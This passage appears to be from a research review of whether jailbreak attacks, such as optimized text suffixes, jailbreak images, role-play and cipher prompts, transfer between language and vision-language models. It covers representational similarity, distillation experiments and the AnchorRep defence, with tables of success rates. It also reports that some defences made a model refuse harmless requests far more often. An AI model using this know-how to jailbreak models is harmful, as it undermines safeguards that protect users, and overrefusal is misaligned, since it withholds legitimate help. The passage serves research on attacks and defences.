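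An earlier study by Niu and colleagues reported successful transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the study gave no baseline and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. When they gave one of the study's target models the request from a published example without any image, the model produced nearly the same answer.

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, also found no transfer, using Chameleon, a model with a different design. Chameleon converts an image into 1,024 discrete tokens and processes them together with the text tokens, without a projector. The table shows how often attacks built on the 7B version produced harmful answers to new requests.

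| Attack | Chameleon-7B (source) | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Best image | 72.5% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Best text suffix | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

Part of this failure comes from how the images were made. Gradients can't pass through the conversion to discrete tokens, so Rando and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation while optimizing the images. In a related test, images of the kind that reached 72.5% worked on 70.0% of requests with the approximation in place, but on none when Chameleon-7B processed them normally. If an image fails on the model it was optimized for, its failure on other models isn't evidence about transfer. A second kind of image is better evidence, because it worked on 47.5% of requests under normal processing but still failed on the other two models. On Chameleon-30B, the text suffixes failed almost as often as the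 images, so the evidence for a contrast between text and images comes mainly from LLaVA-1.6. Even there, a suffix built on 20 requests instead of ten succeeded only 7.5% of the time.

### Two networks with one function

Gupta and colleagues, whose tests of text suffixes came up in the previous section, explain the contrast by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its activations. They start with a proof about two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first network's score for an input x is

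f(x) = w · φ(x)

where φ(x) is a vector of H activations and w is the *readout*, the weights that turn the activations into a score. Now take any invertible matrix Q. Give the second network the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw. Its score is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give every input the same score, so any change to the input that fools one also fools the other.

Suppose instead that the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the activations. The first network's score changes by w · δ and the second's by (Qᵀw) · δ. These changes are equal for every δ only if the matrix leaves the readout unchanged (Qᵀw = w).

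A two-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the first network's activations are (3, 1) and its readout is (1, 0), so the score is 3. Adding (−4, 0) to the activations lowers the score to −1. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives a second network with activations (−1, 3) and readout (0, 1), whose score is also 3. Adding the same (−4, 0) changes its activations to (−5, 3) but leaves the score at 3.

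Gupta and colleagues calculated how much of an activation attack's effect carries over under a random rotation in H dimensions. The strongest attack of a given length points along w. The share of its effect that carries over is the cosine between w and a randomly rotated copy of w, which has mean 0 and variance 1/H. Many language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have H = 4096, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 1.6%. An attack that lowers the first network's score by 10 would typically shift the second's by about 0.16, with increases and decreases equally likely. The chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

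As with Stevinson and colleagues' rotated toy networks, even perfect transfer of input attacks is direct evidence only that two networks compute similar functions.

### Tests on trained networks

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also ran experiments. The cleanest one used ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Universal pixel perturbations developed on one network worked on the others about as often as on the source network, or slightly less often. Perturbations added to a hidden layer worked on the source network but were ineffective on the others, whichever layer was used. Because the networks shared an architecture and training data, this difference in transfer must come from where the attack was applied.

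As one would expect of networks whose neurons rarely match, the same design and data did not give them interchangeable activations.

The results for language models were less clear. A language model converts each token into a vector before processing it. Gupta and colleagues optimized such vectors directly, without requiring them to correspond to any token, for eight models in three groups. Models in the same group used vectors of the same length. The attacks overwhelmingly failed on other models, but they were also unstable on the models they were optimized on, which Gupta and colleagues list as a limitation.

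The comparison used text suffixes, each built on a pair of related vision-language models from Schaeffer and colleagues' collection and tested on 14 others. All eight pairs produced suffixes that transferred to other models.

This comparison somewhat favours text. The 16 models came from only four families and often differed in their vision encoders, which a text-only request doesn't use, so some targets may have had nearly the same language model as the source. But Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even between models that shared a language model, so the difference between text and images is probably real.

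### Is an image an internal input?

The proof concerns attacks on activations. To apply it to jailbreak images, which are made of pixels, Gupta and colleagues argue that an image works like an attack on activations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of their study, attributes the difference in transfer between text and image jailbreaks to how the input enters the model. Text enters through a shared, discrete tokenizer, while each model has its own projector for images, and nothing aligns one model's projector with another's. Consistent with this, they found that no two models had similar vectors for the same images just after the projector, but models with a common language model did by the last layer.

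Taken literally, the claim is wrong. Every model receives pixels in the same form, so if two vision-language models computed the same function of pixels and text, they would share every jailbreak image, even if their projectors differed. The failure to transfer therefore shows that the models compute different functions on these strange images, and a proof that assumes equal functions can't explain the failure.

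A model-specific first step isn't unique to images, and it doesn't always prevent transfer. Pixel attacks transfer between image classifiers, although each classifier learns its own first layer. Zou and colleagues' suffixes transferred between language models that each have their own table of token vectors, including models that divide text into different tokens. Chameleon turns images into discrete tokens, as it does text, but its jailbreak images still failed on other models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the Chameleon models represent images too differently from one another for attacks to transfer, but they didn't test models of that design.

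A looser version of the claim is more plausible. Projectors are trained on ordinary pictures, so nothing in their training makes them produce similar outputs for pictures unlike the training data. An optimized image may exploit outputs that are peculiar to one projector.

Image and text attacks may work in much the same way after the projector. Rando and colleagues tested a defence that retrains a model's internal activations using only text attacks. On Chameleon-7B, it cut the success rate of jailbreak images from about 70% to under 4%, and of text suffixes from 63.8% to 10.0%. The defence also sometimes made the model produce gibberish, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop.

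Schaeffer and colleagues offered a different explanation for the failures: an image gives the attacker too much freedom. A 20-token suffix drawn from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about 10¹⁰⁴ possible versions. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 786,000 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images. With so many options, the search can find an image that exploits quirks found only in the models under attack. This would explain why jailbreaking eight models at once was no harder than jailbreaking one.

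The number of possible perturbations can't by itself explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, though. Attacks that change each value in a standard ImageNet photograph by at most 16 steps often transfer, even with more than 10 to the power of 200,000 possible perturbations. Perhaps having so many options reduces transfer more when the attack has to produce a whole harmful answer instead of one wrong label.

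If image jailbreaks fail to transfer because the search for them has too much freedom, restricting the search should improve transfer without changing the models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, found that it does. They built images on a single model, Qwen2-VL, with and without restrictions on the patterns an image could contain. The table gives success rates on a standard set of harmful requests.

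| Input added to the same text | Qwen2-VL (source) | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | GLM-4.1V | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 10.2% | 10.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 91.2% |
| Unrestricted image | 63.3% | 27.7% | 2.3% | 9.4% | 80.0% |
| Restricted image | 72.7% | 71.9% | 35.8% | 30.0% | 92.9% |

LLaVA-1.6 complied with nearly every request even without the attack, so its results reveal little about transfer. The restricted image made a large difference on the other three targets, including GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer. On three small commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, tested with less harmful requests, average success rose from 20.0% without an attack to 32.3% with one. That comparison did not control for the altered wording that accompanied the image, so some of the rise may be due to the text.

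These results count against the idea that unaligned projectors prevent transfer, because the projectors were no better aligned than before. The restricted images contained smooth, text-like shapes. Cui and colleagues suggest that these shapes work as cues for many models because vision-language models commonly learn to read text in pictures. If so, the projectors do agree on some patterns, and jailbreak images that use only those patterns transfer. *FORCE* (2025) proposes a related explanation in which ordinary jailbreak images transfer poorly because they come to depend on fine pixel detail and on features in a model's early layers. It reports better transfer after reducing that dependence.

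Attacks that make a model misinterpret an image can also transfer. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues made a universal perturbation that causes errors in many versions of CLIP, a widely used vision encoder, and in the vision-language models built on them. The attack targets the encoder, which these models often share. A jailbreak image must also keep its effect through the projector and then overcome the language model's training to refuse.

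### Transfer between aligned models

If misaligned activations stop an attack from transferring, the attack should transfer between models whose activations are aligned. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one small Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved versions during training, for a total of 13 closely related models. Optimized input vectors now transferred consistently, and many worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were optimized on.

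Alignment here is the average cosine between two models' activations for the same text. It was above 0.9 for the related models and below 0.05 for independently developed ones. CKA was above 0.99 for the related models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the independent ones. Because CKA ignores rotations, two independent models can have almost perfect CKA and almost no alignment in the raw coordinates. A high CKA therefore doesn't guarantee that an activation attack will transfer.

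This experiment doesn't isolate the alignment of activations as the cause, because fine-tuned versions of one model also have nearly the same weights and compute nearly the same function. Rotating a single model's activations, and adjusting its later weights to compensate, would change only the alignment.

Gupta and colleagues also attacked vision-language models just behind the projector, by optimizing the vectors that enter the language model. These attacks transferred, although images optimized as pixels had not. The researchers conclude that the projector blocks jailbreak images. But they had also found that no two models' image vectors were similar just behind the projector. The attacks must therefore have transferred because the language models respond similarly to a given vector, and that may simply reflect a shared starting point.

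### The same features in other coordinates

The two networks in the proof are less different than they look. Multiplying the first network's activations by Q⁻¹ gives the second's, so both hold the same information. The attack carries over too, provided that one converts it in the same way:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹δ) = w · δ

Many defenders of universality would say that these networks have the same features written in different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* proposes a standard that would count them as the same whenever Q is a rotation. So the proof shows that input attacks can transfer without shared axes, but not that they can transfer without shared features.

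Suppose two networks each have two activations and a readout of (1, 0), so that only the first activation affects the score. If the first activation is the same in both networks and the second responds to curves in one and to colour in the other, every input attack transfers, but no linear map turns one network's activations into the other's. This example depends on an activation that doesn't affect the score, which a critic could fairly exclude from the network's features.

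Networks with many outputs have less room for such differences. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) presents a theorem about models that score each possible output by a dot product between a representation of the input and a vector for that output. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided the outputs are diverse enough. This roughly means that the differences between the output vectors span the whole representation space. A language model with 4,096 activations in its last hidden layer and 100,000 tokens can meet this condition, but a classifier with 512 activations and ten classes can't, because ten vectors have at most nine independent differences.

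So identical behaviour can reveal something about a language model's internals, but a transfer experiment is far from establishing identical behaviour. It compares answers to a limited set of inputs, while the theorem requires equal probabilities for every input. The theorem also covers only the final representation, which two models could compute with different circuits.

A more direct approach is to fit a linear map between two models and use it to transfer an intervention between them. Researchers have done this with *steering vectors*, which they add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted a map between two models' output token vectors and used it to steer an 8B Llama 3 model with vectors found in the 1B and 3B versions. In most cases the transferred vectors had effects similar to the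 originals'. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) likewise proposes steering large models with vectors found in small ones, using a map between their hidden states.

A linear map between two spaces with thousands of dimensions has millions of parameters, so it can fit its training examples without capturing anything general. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) guards against this by fitting a rotation on one set of concepts and testing it on others, with random directions and a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs as controls. It concludes that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation.

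*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) stresses that even a successful transfer of this kind tests only what a direction does in the target model, not whether the two representations are identical. The paper also distinguishes directions used to detect a concept from directions used to steer towards it, because a general linear map converts the two differently. The proof likewise uses Qᵀ for the readout and Q⁻¹ for the perturbation. The two conversions are the same for a rotation, so comparing them can help show how closely the models' geometry matches.

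The ten ResNet-18s would be good models for applying this to attacks. One could fit a map between two of the networks on ordinary photographs, use it to convert an activation attack that had failed to transfer, and try the converted attack on the second network. If it worked, the original attack would have failed because the networks use different coordinates. If it still failed, even though the map predicted ordinary activations well, the networks would differ in the directions that the attack exploits.

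## Representational similarity and jailbreak transfer

Gupta and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 3 models were near-copies of one another, so testing whether similar activations help attacks transfer requires a wider range of models. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) compared 20 open language models and then trained some to be more like others. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer and colleagues trained models to be less alike.

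### Counting shared neighbours

Angell and colleagues scored similarity by whether two models treat the same prompts as close to one another. They gave both models a large set of prompts and recorded each model's activations at the end of each prompt, in a layer roughly halfway through the network or later. For every prompt, they found the k other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two models have in common:

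similarity(A, B) = average over prompts i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of prompt i in model A. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) said that it used 10,000 prompts and k = 100. Two models with unrelated representations would then score about 0.01, since 100 prompts picked at random from the other 9,999 would include about one of a given prompt's 100 nearest neighbours. Scores above 0.5 were rare.

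Like CKA, the score ignores rotations and works for models whose activation vectors differ in length, but unlike CKA, it also ignores how far apart the more distant prompts are.

The prompts were ordinary harmless instructions. Harmful ones would have made the test partly circular, because two models that refuse the same requests might represent those requests similarly for that reason alone. But an audience member at the talk pointed out that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after safety training, even though its refusals changed completely. Angell replied that similarity on harmless prompts is the weaker kind for this purpose, so finding a correlation with it is a stronger result.

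### What similarity predicted

Angell and colleagues applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from every model, about two million in all, and had another language model judge how harmful and useful the answers were. Ten answers are a much more reliable measure than one, because the same prompt often gets a refusal on one attempt and a fully harmful answer on the next.

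No highly similar pair of models showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Angell described the correlation as loose. So high similarity may be enough for jailbreaks to transfer, but it isn't necessary.

Even the first half of that claim is uncertain, because similar pairs mostly came from the same family, whose models often share training data or were trained on one another's outputs. The jailbreaks were also a fixed set, not built on any of the 20 models, so the "source" is just a model on which a jailbreak works. Two poorly defended models will share many successful jailbreaks even if their internal representations differ.

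The correlation was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Only six of the 20 models are that large, which makes 15 pairs, and three of the six are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. A sample this small can't show that similarity matters more in larger models.

A jailbreak that works on nearly every attempt against the source model is also more likely to transfer than one that works half the time. Similarly, image perturbations are more likely to transfer when they move the image well past the source classifier's decision boundary.

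### Training on another model's harmless answers

To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues used distillation. They trained a smaller *student* model on answers that a larger *teacher* from another model family gave to harmless instructions. They also included about 5,000 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, roughly a tenth of the number of harmless answers, because fine-tuning on harmless text alone tends to destroy a model's safety training. The student never saw the teacher respond to a harmful request.

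Similarity rose in all three pairs, mostly early in training. When Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning that the two models shared an average of 42 of each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, up from 28. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distilling one Llama 3 model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity.

Transfer from student to teacher also rose. The increase was small for the fixed set of jailbreaks, though larger in the pairs with larger models. It was clearer for suffixes optimized on the student. Angell described that increase as marginal for the smallest pair, almost 50% in relative terms for the next, and more than that for the largest. There were only three pairs, and students and teachers grew in size together, so it's hard to say what made the effect larger.

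This supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that distillation helped their Vicuna suffixes work on GPT-3.5, although Meade and colleagues' copy of Llama 2 shows that imitation doesn't always help.

It is less clear that shared features caused the increase. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's words made its outputs more like the teacher's and also changed its activations. Either change could explain the better transfer. The teacher's answers were all harmless, so the student can't have copied harmful answers directly, which is some evidence for shared features. But a student that imitates a teacher on tens of thousands of ordinary instructions may well respond more like it to unusual prompts too, whether or not the two compute their answers in the same way.

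Angell and colleagues' measure of transfer complicates the result for the fixed jailbreaks. They took the jailbreaks that worked well on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. If 100 jailbreaks work on the student and 20 of those also work on the teacher, the transfer rate is 20%. If distillation then makes the student resist 50 of the 80 that fail on the teacher, the rate doubles to 40%, even though the models share no new weaknesses.

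Similarly, one role-play jailbreak was very effective on Qwen 2.5 7B but not on Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen mostly resisted it after being distilled from Llama. Angell presented this as safety passing from teacher to student through harmless data. But the student had also trained on thousands of refusals, and when an audience member asked whether the fine-tuning itself might be responsible, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

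The optimized suffixes are better evidence, because the researchers built new ones for each version of the student. But each search targeted a harmful answer in that version's own words, and the distilled student had learned to write like its teacher. A suffix that pushes a model towards teacher-like text may work better on the teacher for that reason alone.

One further experiment could train the student on a third model's answers, which would show whether transfer to the original teacher rises only when similarity to that teacher does. Another could train the student to match the teacher's nearest neighbours without learning its wording, much as Wiedeman and Wang directly changed the correlation between image networks. If transfer still rose, copied behaviour would be a much weaker explanation.

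### Which kinds of jailbreak transfer

Jailbreaks that used role-play or other ordinary persuasive language transferred far more often than those that disguised the request with a cipher. Angell and colleagues say this is because natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models.

A simpler explanation for part of the gap is that some models can't read the cipher. In the talk, Angell showed a model misreading a request with its vowels removed and giving a harmless answer. Such a jailbreak can only work on models that can decode it, so its failure on another model may be due to a difference in ability and not be evidence about what the two models' safety training has in common.

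Different kinds of jailbreak may also work through different mechanisms. Angell thinks interference with the refusal direction could explain optimized suffixes but perhaps not role-play. But Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, extracted a direction from one class of jailbreaks and found that it could weaken quite different classes, which suggests a common mechanism within a model. If there are several mechanisms, a single similarity score for two models is unlikely to predict transfer equally well for each mechanism.

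### Pushing representations apart

If similar representations cause transfer, making them less similar should reduce it. Wertheizer and colleagues tested this as a defence. They added a small set of trainable weights to a model and trained them to lower the CKA between that model's activations and those of a second, unchanged model, called the *anchor*. The training used 30 harmful prompts and no jailbreaks.

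Defending Mistral-7B cut the success rate of 2,000 suffix attacks from 36% to 1.1%. Of these attacks, 1,900 were built on other models. The other four defended models had started below 3%, so nearly all the evidence comes from Mistral.

Besides the term that separated the two models, the training loss had a term that pulled harmful prompts towards the model's refusal direction, and others that kept Mistral's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. Mistral also trained on example refusals. The table shows the results when Wertheizer and colleagues changed only the weight of the separation term. The last column shows the change in how often Mistral refused harmless requests that sound harmful. Its original refusal rate on these requests was 22.1%.

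| Weight of separation | CKA with anchor on harmful prompts | Attacks from other models that succeeded | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0.58 | 0.0% | +32.4 points |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.0% | +76.4 points |
| 0.7 (chosen) | 0.28 | 1.1% | +4.1 points |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | +49.0 points |

All transferred attacks failed even without the separation term, so refusal training was enough to stop them. The separation term seems mainly to have made the refusals more selective, and it did so at only one of the three weights. Wertheizer and colleagues acknowledge that the parts of the loss depend on one another, but they still call separation the core security mechanism, which this comparison doesn't support.

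They report that separation alone brings attack success close to zero. But the separation strength needed for full protection also degrades the model's answers to harmless prompts, and a model that writes gibberish can't give useful answers to harmful prompts either.

Other results also suggest that the defended models became harder to jailbreak in general:

- Three existing defences that don't involve a second model cut transferred attacks on Mistral to between 1.0% and 1.9%, although they damaged its ordinary answers more.
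- Suffixes optimized directly on the defended Mistral succeeded 36 percentage points less often than those optimized on the original. If the defence had only removed what Mistral shares with other models, attacks built on Mistral itself should have worked about as well as before.
- In preliminary tests on Vicuna, the anchor that reduced attacks from other models the most was an undefended copy of Vicuna.

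One simple explanation for the Vicuna result is that moving a model away from its own original representations also moves it away from any model that resembled the original. But across hundreds of training runs, less similar anchors tended to go with larger reductions in attack success, although within a family the more similar anchors worked better.

*AnchorRep* shows that changing how a model represents harmful prompts can stop transferred jailbreaks, but it does not establish that the jailbreaks had worked because the model's representations resembled those of other models.

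### Opposite correlations within and across families

Wertheizer and colleagues chose this defence because they had found that CKA on harmful prompts correlated with the transfer of optimized suffixes. The correlation was +0.91 for pairs of models from the same family, but −0.34 for pairs from different families. Both are rank correlations, so they measure whether more similar pairs tend to have more transfer. Three other similarity measures gave the same reversal of sign.

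The positive correlation looks very strong, but it pools model families that differ in both CKA and how easy they are to jailbreak. Of the 26 pairs, 15 are between Mistral-7B and closely related models. These pairs have a CKA of about 1.00, and many of the models are easy to jailbreak. The remaining pairs are mostly from the Llama family, where CKA is somewhat lower and several models are very hard to jailbreak. All 15 Mistral pairs have higher transfer rates than any of the other 11. If they all had higher CKA too, the difference between the groups would produce a correlation of about 0.73 even if CKA did not predict transfer rate within either group.

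Wertheizer and colleagues also left out Hermes-2, a relative of Mistral. Attacks built on Hermes-2 worked well on its relatives, but attacks built on those relatives rarely worked on Hermes-2, despite the high CKA. Including it lowers the correlation to +0.78. They regard Hermes-2 as a source of noise, but it is a counterexample to the idea that attacks transfer between models with similar representations.

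Weakly defended targets can also explain the negative correlation across families. The Llama models are quite similar to the two models in the third family, Qwen and Yi. On a measure that compares how two models rank the distances between harmful prompts, these pairs score 72 to 84 out of 100. Mistral and its relatives score below 15 with all of them. Averaging the published transfer rates gives the following picture:

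| Source | Target | Similarity | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama family, Qwen or Yi | Mistral family | Low | 44% |
| Mistral family | Llama family, Qwen or Yi | Low | 10% |
| Llama family | Qwen or Yi, and the reverse | High | 8% |

The dissimilar pairs have more transfer only because attacks on the Mistral family succeed so often. Attacks from Mistral models on the other model in each pair succeed about as rarely as attacks between similar models. Wertheizer and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair, which hides this difference. The negative sign is therefore poor evidence that similarity prevents transfer.

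A fairer test keeps the target fixed and compares how well attacks from related models work on it with how well attacks from other models do. The next table does this for seven targets, using the same published rates.

| Target | Attacks built on its own family | Attacks built on other models |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralChat | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Zephyr | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| Starling | 54.3% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 33.8% | 27.3% |
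| Orca-2 | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Vicuna | 10.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The success rate of transferred suffixes depends heavily on the target model but hardly at all on the source model's family. Suffixes from the same family work modestly better on Starling and Mistral-7B, but not on most of the other targets. Starling's difference comes partly from OpenChat, whose representations are almost identical to its own. Similarity in the models' activations, at least as measured here, explains little about which suffixes work on a given target.

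The table could still support universality. Attacks built on unrelated models succeed on NeuralChat nearly three quarters of the time, perhaps because all these models share a weakness that is only masked in the well-defended ones. But NeuralChat may comply with most harmful requests anyway, or may do so when almost any odd string is added. Measuring how often it complies without a suffix, or with a random one, would help distinguish these explanations.

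A related result for Mistral makes the second possibility more plausible. Suffixes optimized for one request worked on unrelated requests 51.3% of the time, and poorly optimized suffixes worked about as well as well-optimized ones. Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that successful suffixes all exploit a common direction inside the model. But if how well a suffix is optimized hardly matters, the suffixes may succeed mainly because Mistral's refusals are easy to disrupt.

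Even without these problems, the correlation within families would be weak evidence for universality, which concerns networks that learn separately. Zephyr and NeuralChat are fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and inherited its features along with its weights, so their similarity is unsurprising. Only pairs from different families can test the hypothesis, and in those pairs the strength of the target's defences obscures any effect of similarity. Angell and colleagues' overall correlation has a related weakness, because their most similar pairs also tended to come from the same family.

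### Training data as a common cause

Similarity and transfer could also rise together without either causing the other. Wertheizer and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li, Vu and colleagues, *Causes and consequences of representational similarity in machine learning models*, as evidence that overlap in training data drives both. Models trained on much the same text may develop similar activations and similar responses to strange prompts. In that case, similarity would predict transfer even if changing the activations alone had no effect on transfer.

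This fits the dataset explanation of transfer between image classifiers, although Richards and colleagues found that more overlap in training images didn't reliably make attacks more successful. The explanation is difficult to check for language models because many developers don't publish their training data, and because two collections of web text can contain the same regularities without sharing many documents.

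Distillation doesn't remove the problem, because the teacher's answers are also training data. They contain regularities the teacher learned from text the student may never have seen. So when a student becomes more similar to its teacher and shares more of its weaknesses, training on those answers may have caused both changes.

Repeating Wiedeman and Wang's experiment with language models, keeping the text fixed and penalizing similarity between the models' activations, would distinguish between the two explanations. The models would need the same safety training, and each would have to remain about as hard to jailbreak directly as it was without the penalty.
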